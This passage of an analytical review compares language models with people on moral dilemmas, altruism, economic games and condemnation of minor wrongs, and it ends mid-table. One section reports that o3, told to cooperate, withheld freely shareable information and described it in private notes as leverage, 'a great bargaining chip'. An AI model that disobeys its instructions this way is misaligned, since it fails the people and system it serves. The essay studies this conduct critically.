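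In Huang's results, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both had small overall gaps. GPT-5.4 mini seems to be robust, because it was close to a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas and so could easily have been swayed. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three, and according to the fitted curve, its gap was small because a pull towards "no" was offset by a pull towards the first option.

This could also explain the higher omission bias rates that Lee and colleagues found on harder dilemmas. Difficulty may make models more reluctant to act, but it would also increase the influence of the word "no" on their answers, and the results fit both explanations.

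Reasoning before answering usually reduces the largest effects, but not always, and not in the same way in every model. With reasoning, the visible gap moved towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly removed a preference for the last option, from −0.13 to −0.02, but the effect of the word itself remained. GPT-5.4 mini started with almost no gap but had one of +0.19, towards "yes", at the low setting. In Luna, the visible gap barely changed across the three settings, while the verdict effect fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

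Turning on a reasoning setting also doesn't guarantee that a model will reason in writing before it answers. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1%. A study that compares models "with and without reasoning" may therefore be comparing two sets of answers that nearly all lack it.

### Answers in the model's own words

Huang's other remedy is to remove the answer options. The model states in its own words what it would do in the dilemma, and two other models record which course it chose. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5% committed to a course in the judgment of both recording models. The two agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a course at all.

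The recorded choices also matched the rating scales, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 configurations tested, although a correlation can be high even when there is a constant shift towards one side. The dilemmas are well known and may have appeared in the models' training data. Still, free text removes the most obvious source of the problem, because the models don't have a "no" option to favour, and it is closer to how people ask for advice.

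### The preference that remains

Cheung and colleagues' finding holds under the most relevant of these controls, in which "yes" stands for inaction as often as "no" does, so a habit of saying "no" cancels out of the average. The models' stronger preference for inaction persisted in the reworded dilemmas and in the Reddit scenarios, where Dolan reports a yes–no bias as well. GPT-4o offers some further support. The earlier version of the paper reports that it preferred inaction without tending to answer "no", so its preference must have had another source.

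The size of the preference is less certain. A preference for answering "no" probably inflated it wherever inaction was always "no", perhaps by as much as 15 points relative to people on the estimate above. The problem is most serious for OMIT, where the omission bias rate minus the action bias rate is exactly the share of "no" answers minus the share of "yes" answers. A model with the 15-point preference for "no" from the first example, and no preference for inaction, would answer "no" 65% of the time and score +0.30. Only three of the thirteen models Lee and colleagues tested scored higher. Those models may well prefer inaction, but the benchmark can't show it until "yes" is the passive answer to some of its questions.

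It is still unclear how much of the newest models' preference for inaction is a habit of answering no. Huang's test doesn't score inaction, so a model could show no yes–no bias on it and still favor inaction. Six of Huang's stories could be used for a better test, because each has a version about acting and a version about failing to act. Comparing models' free-text answers to those pairs with people's answers would measure the preference for inaction without asking a yes-or-no question.

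## Do models choose the altruistic option more often than people?

In the first study by Cheung and colleagues, models chose the altruistic option more often than people did across nine collective action problems. In a drought, for example, everyone benefits if all households use less water, but a household that keeps watering its lawn barely affects the supply. Dolan also mentions donating to people in greater need and helping a competitor, which are closer to plain generosity.

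In the 404 Media figures given earlier, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it more often than people did only when it required no action, at a rate of 99.25%. If these figures are right, the models may just prefer inaction and not be more altruistic than people.

### Is the extra altruism only a preference for inaction?

A model that preferred inaction and had no lean towards altruism would almost always choose the altruistic option when it required no action, and almost never when it required action. These models chose it about half the time when it required action, as people did, so something must have offset their preference for inaction.

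Let *A* be the lean towards altruism and *I* the lean towards inaction, both in percentage points away from an even split. Then

50 + *A* − *I* = 50 when altruism requires action,

50 + *A* + *I* = 99.25 when it requires none.

On average, the models choose the altruistic option about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, a difference of 25 points. The models' preference for inaction is also about 25 points. It determines which problems show the extra altruism, but its effects cancel out in the average.

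The preference for inaction cancels out only if the two kinds of problem are equally common, and nine problems can't divide evenly unless each one has both versions. If the altruistic option were to do nothing in six problems and to act in three, the models' average would be 83%, and 8 of the 33 extra points would come from the preference for inaction. The sacrifices might also be easier in one group of problems than in the other, although this is less likely because people chose altruism at similar rates in both.

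The example in 404 Media raises a further doubt. You have a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people, and the question is either "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?" Staying is both the altruistic choice and the passive one under either wording, so the question changes but the required action doesn't. A habit of answering "no" wouldn't explain the result either, because it would raise the rate of altruistic answers to "Do you quit?", and the article reports a lower rate for that wording.

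A cleaner test would ask four questions about each problem, as in the injured deer example. During a drought, for instance, your sprinkler could be set to come on tonight unless you turn it off, or to stay off unless you turn it on.

People may not be quite as indifferent to the default as the 404 Media figures suggest. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports an experiment in which people had to choose between a loved one and the collective good. They chose the collective good 46% of the time when that meant doing nothing and 38% when it meant acting. This 8-point gap is much smaller than the models' 49-point gap, but the two aren't directly comparable because sacrificing a loved one is much more serious than saving water.

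### Agreeing that people ought to give

Rating a statement avoids the problem, because neither agreeing nor disagreeing counts as doing nothing. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a set of nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money you don't need when donating it would do others a lot of good. The other four are about instrumental harm, such as whether the deaths of innocent people can be necessary if more people survive overall.

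The researchers gave each statement to the models with six sets of instructions, some of which reversed the scale, and repeated each version ten times. They discarded five of the thirty average scores because the model's answers were too inconsistent. The table shows the rest, with the signed difference from the human average in brackets.

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
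| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 (+2.49) | 2.42 (−0.89) |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 (+2.19) | discarded |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 (+2.17) | 1.65 (−1.66) |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 (+1.93) | 3.22 (−0.09) |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 (+1.84) | discarded |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 (+1.72) | 3.72 (+0.41) |
| ChatGPT (0613) | 4.78 (+1.13) | 3.03 (−0.28) |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 (+0.98) | discarded |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 (+0.78) | 2.12 (−1.19) |
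| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 (+0.56) | 2.11 (−1.20) |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 (+0.36) | 2.02 (−1.29) |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 (−0.01) | 2.04 (−1.27) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 (−0.50) | 1.53 (−1.78) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 (−0.52) | 2.97 (−0.34) |
| Falcon 40B | discarded | discarded |
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Eleven of the fourteen usable beneficence scores are above the human average, while ten of the eleven usable harm scores are below it. A habit of agreeing with statements would have raised both sets of scores. Most of these models endorse larger sacrifices for strangers than people do, but are less willing to accept harming some people to benefit others. This combination doesn't match any established moral theory.

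Smaller models account for most of the extra beneficence. GPT-4 matched the human average almost exactly, Llama 3 70B scored slightly higher than people but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus scored lower. Only six models averaged above 5, the score for slight agreement. All these models are now old, and if larger models tend to be closer to people, current ones might show little excess on this scale.

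The human averages seem reliable. They come from 282 people, most of them college-educated, but a survey of 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries produced similar averages of 3.88 and 3.38. Nine of the models also rated 90 new statements, which GPT-4 wrote and three experts on utilitarianism checked. The models' averages changed by at most 0.8 points, so the results don't depend on the original nine statements, although no people rated the new ones.

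### Advising, predicting and playing

Researchers ask models to advise a person whether to give, to predict what a person would give, or to decide how much to give when the model itself is the player. The answers can differ, just as someone can believe that we ought to give more without giving more. Cheung and colleagues asked for advice and predictions. A model that chooses the altruistic option 99.25% of the time, when people choose it about half the time, is wrong as a predictor but could be giving good advice.

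*A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) tests how accurately models predict people's selfishness. We couldn't infer from a high score how generous a model's own choices or advice would be, because a model might predict selfishness accurately and still advise generosity.

In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) told 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, that they were advising a friend. The 17 scenarios included whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move, and whether to keep $100 or donate all of it. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and Andric randomised the order of the options. On average, the models recommended the generous option 65.6% of the time, and their individual rates ranged from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo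 to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Andric compared these rates with the 50% expected by chance, but didn't give the scenarios to people. If people recommended the generous option 75% of the time, the models would be less altruistic than people on average. The scenarios also offer only two options, which are quite stark. When a pilot version included a balanced third option, all the models chose it every time.

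The same models rated their agreement with statements about their own altruism at an average of 5.65 out of 7. Andric converts this to 77.5% and concludes that models overestimate their altruism by about 12 percentage points. But the 77.5% measures how strongly the models agree that they are altruistic. It isn't a prediction of how often they would choose the generous option in these scenarios, some of which ask for a large sacrifice. Andric also acknowledges that recommending altruism to a friend differs from choosing it for oneself.

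*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) investigates the case where a model handles money for someone else. If the model gives half of its user's money to a stranger, the user loses that money, so the same split that looks generous in a game could be bad service.

### Dividing money

The dictator game is the usual test of a player's generosity. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who can't refuse the split or retaliate. In Engel's 2011 analysis of many such experiments, people gave away about 28% of the money on average.

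In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models divide $10, running each of ten neutral wordings of the instructions ten times. Most models usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B did so often. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception, favouring itself more often than the others did.

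A preference for inaction can't explain this generosity, because the model has to name a split whatever it decides, and if any choice counts as leaving things as they are, it is keeping the money. But an equal split is also the social norm in this game. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* adopts one account of human behaviour, in which people weigh the money they would keep against the discomfort of breaking the norm. A model can't spend the $10, so it gives up nothing by naming the fair split. It may give 50% only because it follows the norm and, unlike people, who usually play for real money, isn't tempted to keep more.

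Some models' generosity also changed easily with the prompt. Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the general instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The system prompts written for DeepSeek's and Grok's chatbots made several models considerably more generous, while a short one such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little. Gemini tended to give away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Gemini was also much more generous when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". DeepSeek and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout.

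Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that none of twelve open-weight models came within 5 percentage points of the human average in the dictator game. This result doesn't show whether the models were above or below that average, but two other games in the study do show the direction of the differences.

In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. People offer about 40% on average. Eight of the models offered 47% to 60%, one offered 40%, and three offered 20% to 22%. A generous offer may be strategic, since it makes rejection less likely.

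In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. People's average cooperation rates across studies range from 20% to 50%. Under the standard instructions, ten of the twelve models tested cooperated more than people did, in over 70% of rounds, and the other two cooperated in fewer than 10%. In some models, the extra cooperation depends on details that should be irrelevant. Swapping the order in which the two actions were listed lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1.

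### Changing how much a model gives

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal processes behind giving in Llama-3.1-8B. The model played the dictator game with $100. The researchers took the ten most probable next pieces of text, kept those that were valid amounts and averaged them, weighted by probability, instead of collecting single answers. For example, if the only valid amounts were $50, with a probability of 0.6, and $0, with a probability of 0.2, the recorded gift would be $37.50.

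With neutral instructions, the model gave 46.4%. Describing it as "a generous decision maker" raised this to 49.1%, while describing it as "a selfish decision maker" lowered it to 22.1%, only 6 points below the human average.

Zhang and colleagues used the contrast between those two words to find out which internal signals matter. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers in which many signals are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that rewrites such a list as a sum of relatively few features, which often correspond to recognisable meanings. If **h** is the list of numbers at the end of the prompt and **d** is the direction of a feature, the feature's score is

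(**h** with "generous" − **h** with "selfish") · **d**.

A large positive score means the generous prompt pushes the model in the feature's direction, and a large negative score means the selfish prompt does. The researchers kept features that scored strongly, and with the same sign, on this pair of prompts and eight variations of it. They then selected the top 2,048 (0.024% of all features). These were concentrated in the middle layers. Some promote words such as "split" and "equal", and others promote "zero" and "minimal".

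Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these features affect giving or merely accompany it. They ran the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. They did this separately for features that were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems and for those more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Replacing the first group lowered giving by 10.3 points, over a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Replacing the second group lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the unclassified features lowered it by 0.6.

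They also combined both groups into a single adjustment, **f**, and added it to the model's internal numbers under the neutral prompt:

adjusted **h** = **h** + α**f**.

Positive values of α moved the model towards an equal split, and negative values towards giving nothing. The same adjustment also changed its behaviour in other games but barely affected its answers to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't just make the model produce higher or lower numbers.

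These experiments show that the features influence giving in one small model, but they don't explain why that model, without being told to be generous, gives more than people do. The features might represent the role the prompt assigns rather than concern for the other player. The positive adjustment also moved the model towards equality, which looks more like fairness than self-sacrifice.

The trust game results are another reason not to read the 46.4% as general generosity. In that game, an investor sends money to a second player, the amount grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Without any adjustment, Llama-3.1-8B invested an average of 16.4% of its money, much less than the human average of 50% that Bin Tareaf uses, even though the same model gave away more than people in the other game. Adjusting the model in one direction raised its average investment to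 43.2%, and adjusting it in the other direction cut it to 2.8%. The trust game isn't a pure measure of altruism, because an investor who expects little back has a selfish reason to send little.

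## Do models that reason before answering stay generous?

Cheung and colleagues found extra altruism in models that all answered without reasoning first. Many newer models do reason first, and two studies from 2025 reported that these cooperate far less. If that is right, the altruism may be limited to one generation of models. Both studies relied on the public goods game, which reduces a collective action problem to a few numbers.

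### How the game works

Four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to pay into a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, regardless of who paid. A player who pays *c* tokens ends up with

20 − *c* + (2 × everyone's payments) / 4.

Each token paid in is worth 2 tokens to the group but returns only 0.5 to the giver. So your result depends on the others like this:

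| | The other three pay everything | The other three pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| You pay 20 | You end with 40 | You end with 10 |
| You pay nothing | You end with 50 | You end with 20 |

Paying nothing leaves you 10 tokens better off in either column, but if all four players reason this way, each gets 20 tokens when they could have had 40.

People usually fall somewhere in between, contributing 37.7% of their tokens on average, or about 7.5 out of 20. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) takes this figure from Zelmer's 2003 review of the experiments and uses it as a human baseline. Contributions aren't always altruistic, because in a repeated game a player may earn more by keeping the others contributing. That motive is absent in a single round among strangers.

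### The same game with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play one round of this game, in which it could either contribute all 100 points or keep them all. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials. They then made it write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. Five or six steps cut how often it contributed by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

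They also compared four pairs of models in three cooperation games. Each pair had one model with reasoning and one without. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives 200.

| Without → with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
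| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → its Thinking version | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, but by very different amounts. The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it is the same model with reasoning switched off and on, and its cooperation fell by only 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. o1 differs from GPT-4o in its training as well as its reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole fall from 96% to 20% to reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning.

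The dictator game also gives a different picture from the other two. People give away about 28% in it, so all four reasoning models were still at or above the human average. R1 gave away 28% and never once cooperated in the other games. (Li and Shirado tested no people themselves, and the 37.7% for the public goods game is a share of tokens, which isn't quite comparable with how often a model makes an all-or-nothing contribution.)

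In three other games, players could give up points to punish someone who had been unfair to them or to a third party. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts. Those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less in one game and more in the other two, so reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of GPT-4o alone kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of o1 alone cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, 57.5% of the first choices were cooperative, but the rate eventually settled below 50%. Over the rounds, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated more. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

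### Repeated games with punishment

The other 2025 study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues), let players choose which rules to play under. Seven players played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, they joined one of two institutions, each with its own pot, and received 20 tokens to contribute or keep. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, so if all seven joined the same institution, each contributed token returned only 0.23 to the giver. In one institution, members could then spend a token to add one to another member's earnings or take three away.

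| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four models at the top don't reason before answering, and the rest do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort them by how their contributions developed:

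- **Increasingly cooperative.** All four non-reasoning models built up high contributions and kept them, mostly in the institution with punishment.
- **Increasingly defecting.** o1-mini contributed less and less, left that institution and ended up paying nothing.
- **No change.** o3-mini at low and medium reasoning kept paying roughly 10 tokens whatever happened.
- **Unstable.** o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning swung between cooperating and free-riding.

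The o3-mini rows don't fit the paper's title well. They are the only rows that vary the amount of reasoning within one model, and the average contribution rises with it, from 9.3 to 12.6. I wouldn't rely much on this increase, since the high setting had only one run and produced both large contributions and a lot of free-riding, but these rows aren't evidence that more reasoning means less giving.

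In the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired this design, people contributed 18.3 tokens, more than 90% of what they had. The usual share is 37.7%, and they presumably gave more because they could punish free-riders. Only Llama-3.3-70B matched them. GPT-4o, which looks remarkably generous in a single round, gave about a quarter less than people did, so even the models that don't reason weren't more generous than people under these rules.

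### Helping at no cost

Free-riding in these games earns the player something. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from one another to finish tasks. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program that always requests and shares pieces, and submits finished tasks at once, completes 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

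Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% and o3-mini reached 50%. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than o3-mini, reached only 17%. Across the eight models tested, general capability, measured by a public chatbot ranking, had almost no correlation with performance (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

A low score might mean that a model is unwilling to share information or that it can't organise its tasks. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 scored 95%, so it could organise its tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it scored 15%. Its written reasoning also suggests that it was unwilling to share. In 39% of its private notes, o3 discussed withholding information or using it as leverage,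 and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4 wrote any such notes. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output.

The evidence that o3-mini is uncooperative is weaker. It scored 17% when it only had to answer requests, which Yadav and colleagues treat as a failure to cooperate, but in the ordinary version it answered 95% of requests and scored 50%. It's odd that automating part of its job lowered its score so much. Perhaps there were more automatic requests than it could handle, in which case that condition doesn't measure only its willingness to cooperate.

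There is no human comparison here, and an agent that loses nothing by sharing isn't altruistic in the sense of giving something up. Still, an agent that follows its instructions should share, and a purely selfish one has no reason not to, so selfishness alone can't explain o3's result.

### Models from 2026

In more recent work, models that reason were not generally more selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Three older models without reasoning cooperated in 43% to 57% of rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which reason, cooperated in 52% to 57%. The newer models were selective, cooperating 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

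The models differed in the last round, when cooperating can't bring any later benefit. With a generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. So models can behave identically for the first 19 rounds while following different policies. de Melo and colleagues also point out that the two generations differ in much more than reasoning, including their training data and safety training.

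Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game in which six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to fill a shared pool to 120, which is 20 each if they contribute equally. If they fall short, there is a known probability that a catastrophe wipes out whatever everyone has kept. Players never get their contributions back, so contributing is useful only for avoiding the catastrophe.

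When the probability is zero, paying in helps nobody. Four of the five models did so anyway. The table shows the average contribution per player at zero risk under three prompts:

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
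| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first four would look generous in an ordinary public goods game. Here their payments do no good, so a habit of paying the fair share explains them better than concern for others does. Grok and Qwen may have wasted some units through poor arithmetic, because the prompt doesn't show the running total. Even at a 10% risk, a player in a group that pays nothing keeps 36 units on average, compared with 20 in a group that meets the target with equal shares. Human groups in the original experiment never reached the target at that risk, while Claude and Gemini reached it in nearly every game across all the risk levels. Extreme caution could lead a player to pay at a 10% risk, but it can't explain paying when there is no risk.

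### Why would reasoning reduce giving?

The simplest explanation is that reasoning lets a model work out that free-riding earns it the most in a one-shot public goods game. There is good evidence that reasoning models follow payoffs more closely. In a game that de Melo and colleagues included, where cooperating is always more profitable, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always cooperated. Some of the older models' generosity may therefore be a failure to work out which choice earns more. In the games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B defended a full contribution as a way to maximise "the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", although under those rules it gets back less than it puts in unless other players reward it.

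But models that can work out the selfish choice don't always make it. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked models whether contributing or keeping everything would pay more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, yet in the game they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking still contributed 93% of the time in a single round, where it had nothing to gain by contributing.

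The effect of reasoning seems to depend on which goal the model adopts when the prompt gives none. Li and Shirado's prompt doesn't tell the player to maximise its own points, but one of GPT-4o's five-step plans ended with a step about ensuring self-interest. Once the plan includes that step, the model's decision is more or less settled. A goal supplied in the prompt can have the same effect. In the last column of the table above, a single passage about the player's own payoff took Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18.0 units to 0.3. If different models adopt different goals, that would also explain why reasoning affects them so differently.

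A related suggestion is that models may treat a bare prompt about points and multipliers as a mathematics exercise, where the expected answer maximises the score. This is plausible for Li and Shirado's prompts, which contain little else. However, when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retested Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini with a prompt written as a story, the contrast between sustained cooperation and defection largely remained. Giving reasoning models and people the everyday problems of Cheung and colleagues, such as saving water in a drought, would help, but none of these studies did so.

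Training might also be responsible. Developers train reasoning models heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and reward them for getting the highest score, which could lead them to maximize their score in games too. Li and Shirado suggest, more loosely, that reasoning methods descend partly from poker programs, which were built to beat an opponent. No one has tested either idea directly, by comparing one model before and after that training. The indirect evidence is mixed. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, but o3 bargained over free information and Gemini handed it out. Affonso ran 25 models through ten cooperation games and found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude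 Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other.

Cooperation can also decline without reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout answered without reasoning and always cooperated in a public goods game when it saw no history, but only about 70% of the time when it saw the longest history. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation in a repeated public goods game started at roughly 40% to 60% and declined over ten rounds, much as it does in groups of people.

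### Are current models more altruistic than people?

Current models do not, in general, stay generous. In Affonso's games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but this is only a rough guide, because the models played repeated games and the larger ones faced only scripted opponents. Even Claude Opus 4.6 was reciprocating rather than being selfless, since it cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and under 5% of the time after its partner had defected. Its final rounds are better evidence of generosity, because it still cooperated in 57% of them, compared with 10% to 20% for people.

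A single model's score can also differ greatly from one study to another. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 of Li and Shirado's public goods games but cooperated only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's tests. Even after a partner had just cooperated, it did so only 12.5% of the time, so unfriendly partners don't explain the gap. Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model in the games with punishment, cooperated after 14% of its partners' cooperative moves in Affonso's tests. Because results vary this much, anyone describing how altruistic a model is has to specify the game and the prompt.

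The experiments with games don't test the altruism that Cheung and colleagues measured in described dilemmas. Reasoning models might free-ride in games played for points and still advise people to save water.

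## Do models condemn minor wrongs more harshly than people?

A wrong counts as minor here if people in the human baseline rate it as only slightly wrong. Researchers have measured harshness by asking respondents how wrong an act is, letting them pay to punish it, and asking them how onlookers would react. The results are mixed. Several models punish slight unfairness far more often than people do, and models predict more anger and interference from onlookers than people do. But only some models rate everyday wrongs as worse than people do, and many are more lenient than people when the wrongdoer asks for the verdict.

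If researchers use the same human ratings to pick out minor wrongs and to judge a model, the model can look harsher than it is. Suppose the public would rate an act 2.0 for wrongness, but the three people who judge it give an average of 1.3. The act then counts as minor, and a model that answers exactly 2.0 seems 0.7 too harsh. Acts whose raters happened to be severe don't offset this, because they drop out of the minor group. Researchers can avoid the problem by using half of the raters' answers to choose the minor wrongs and comparing the model with the other half.

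### Ratings of wrongness

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, gave six models 450 short descriptions of people breaking everyday norms, such as a man wearing his friend's underwear. They also recruited 871 people on Prolific to judge three descriptions each. These people considered 73% of the acts morally wrong.

All three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B), whose parameters anyone can download, rated the acts as worse than people did. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated them about the same as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them as significantly less wrong. Rai and colleagues chose open models that they could run on their own hardware, so the difference may be due as much to the models' size as to their openness. The averages also cover all 450 acts, including the serious ones, so they don't show whether the open models judge minor wrongs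 in particular more harshly than people do.

Even if a model rates minor wrongs more harshly than people do, that might only reflect how it uses the scale. As the earlier made-up example showed, a model that avoids low numbers will seem harsh about minor wrongs, but the harshness disappears when the scale is reversed. A pull towards the middle of the scale also makes a model seem harsh about minor wrongs, and reversing the scale doesn't change that. Suppose wrongness runs from 1 to 5 and a model moves every rating halfway to 3. It gives 2.2 to a minor wrong that people rate 1.4, and 3.8 to a serious one that people rate 4.6. If the scale measures acceptability instead, people give the minor wrong 4.6 and the model gives it 3.8, so the model still seems too harsh. We can detect the pull from the serious wrong, which the model rates too mildly on both scales.

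Rai and colleagues found this kind of clustering when they asked how strongly people would feel various emotions. Human answers were spread across the scale, while the models' answers bunched around the middle. The same clustering could affect the models' ratings of wrongness, and sorting the 450 acts by severity would help to reveal it. But it probably isn't the whole explanation, because if all six models shared it, it wouldn't put the open models' ratings above people's and Claude's below them.

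The small version of GPT-4 that Schröder and colleagues tested seems to do the opposite and avoid the middle of the scale. It rated bad acts more harshly than people did and good acts more warmly. Minor wrongs lie just below the middle, so avoiding it makes them look grave, just as it makes fairly good acts look excellent. For example, people gave +2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and the model gave +3.7. Judging minor wrongs more severely wouldn't raise the ratings of good acts, so at least part of this model's apparent harshness probably comes from how it uses the scale.

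### Paying to punish

Neither habit can affect a choice between punishing and not punishing. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. The division is either equal or favours the divider, by between 16:14 and 20:10. The respondent is a bystander with 10 points, who can give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's share to zero. The other player gets nothing extra. The 1,017 human participants, all native Chinese speakers, played 60 rounds that covered every combination of division and points given up. Four models each played the same rounds 1,017 times, each time with a prompt describing one participant's age, gender and psychological test scores.

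People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models accepted an equal split but punished at high rates at 16:14, and those rates stayed stable up to 20:10. The price affected the models less than it affected people.

Liu and colleagues use odds ratios to compare how often models and people punished. The odds of punishing are the probability of punishing divided by the probability of not punishing, and the odds ratio is the model's odds divided by people's. The ratio was 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1, 34.8 for GPT-3.5 and 11.7 for o3-mini. If people punished in 30% of rounds, a ratio of 11.7 would mean that the model punished in about 83%.

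Some of this excess comes from the way the experiment worked. Before deciding, every respondent had to report how positive or negative they felt, and a second experiment found that this question makes people and models punish more. It affected some models much more than it affected people. We can get a rough idea of how much this matters by working with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, since effects on that scale can be added and subtracted:

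| Model | Log of the odds ratio | Extra effect of the emotion question, relative to people | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 1.03 | 2.77 |
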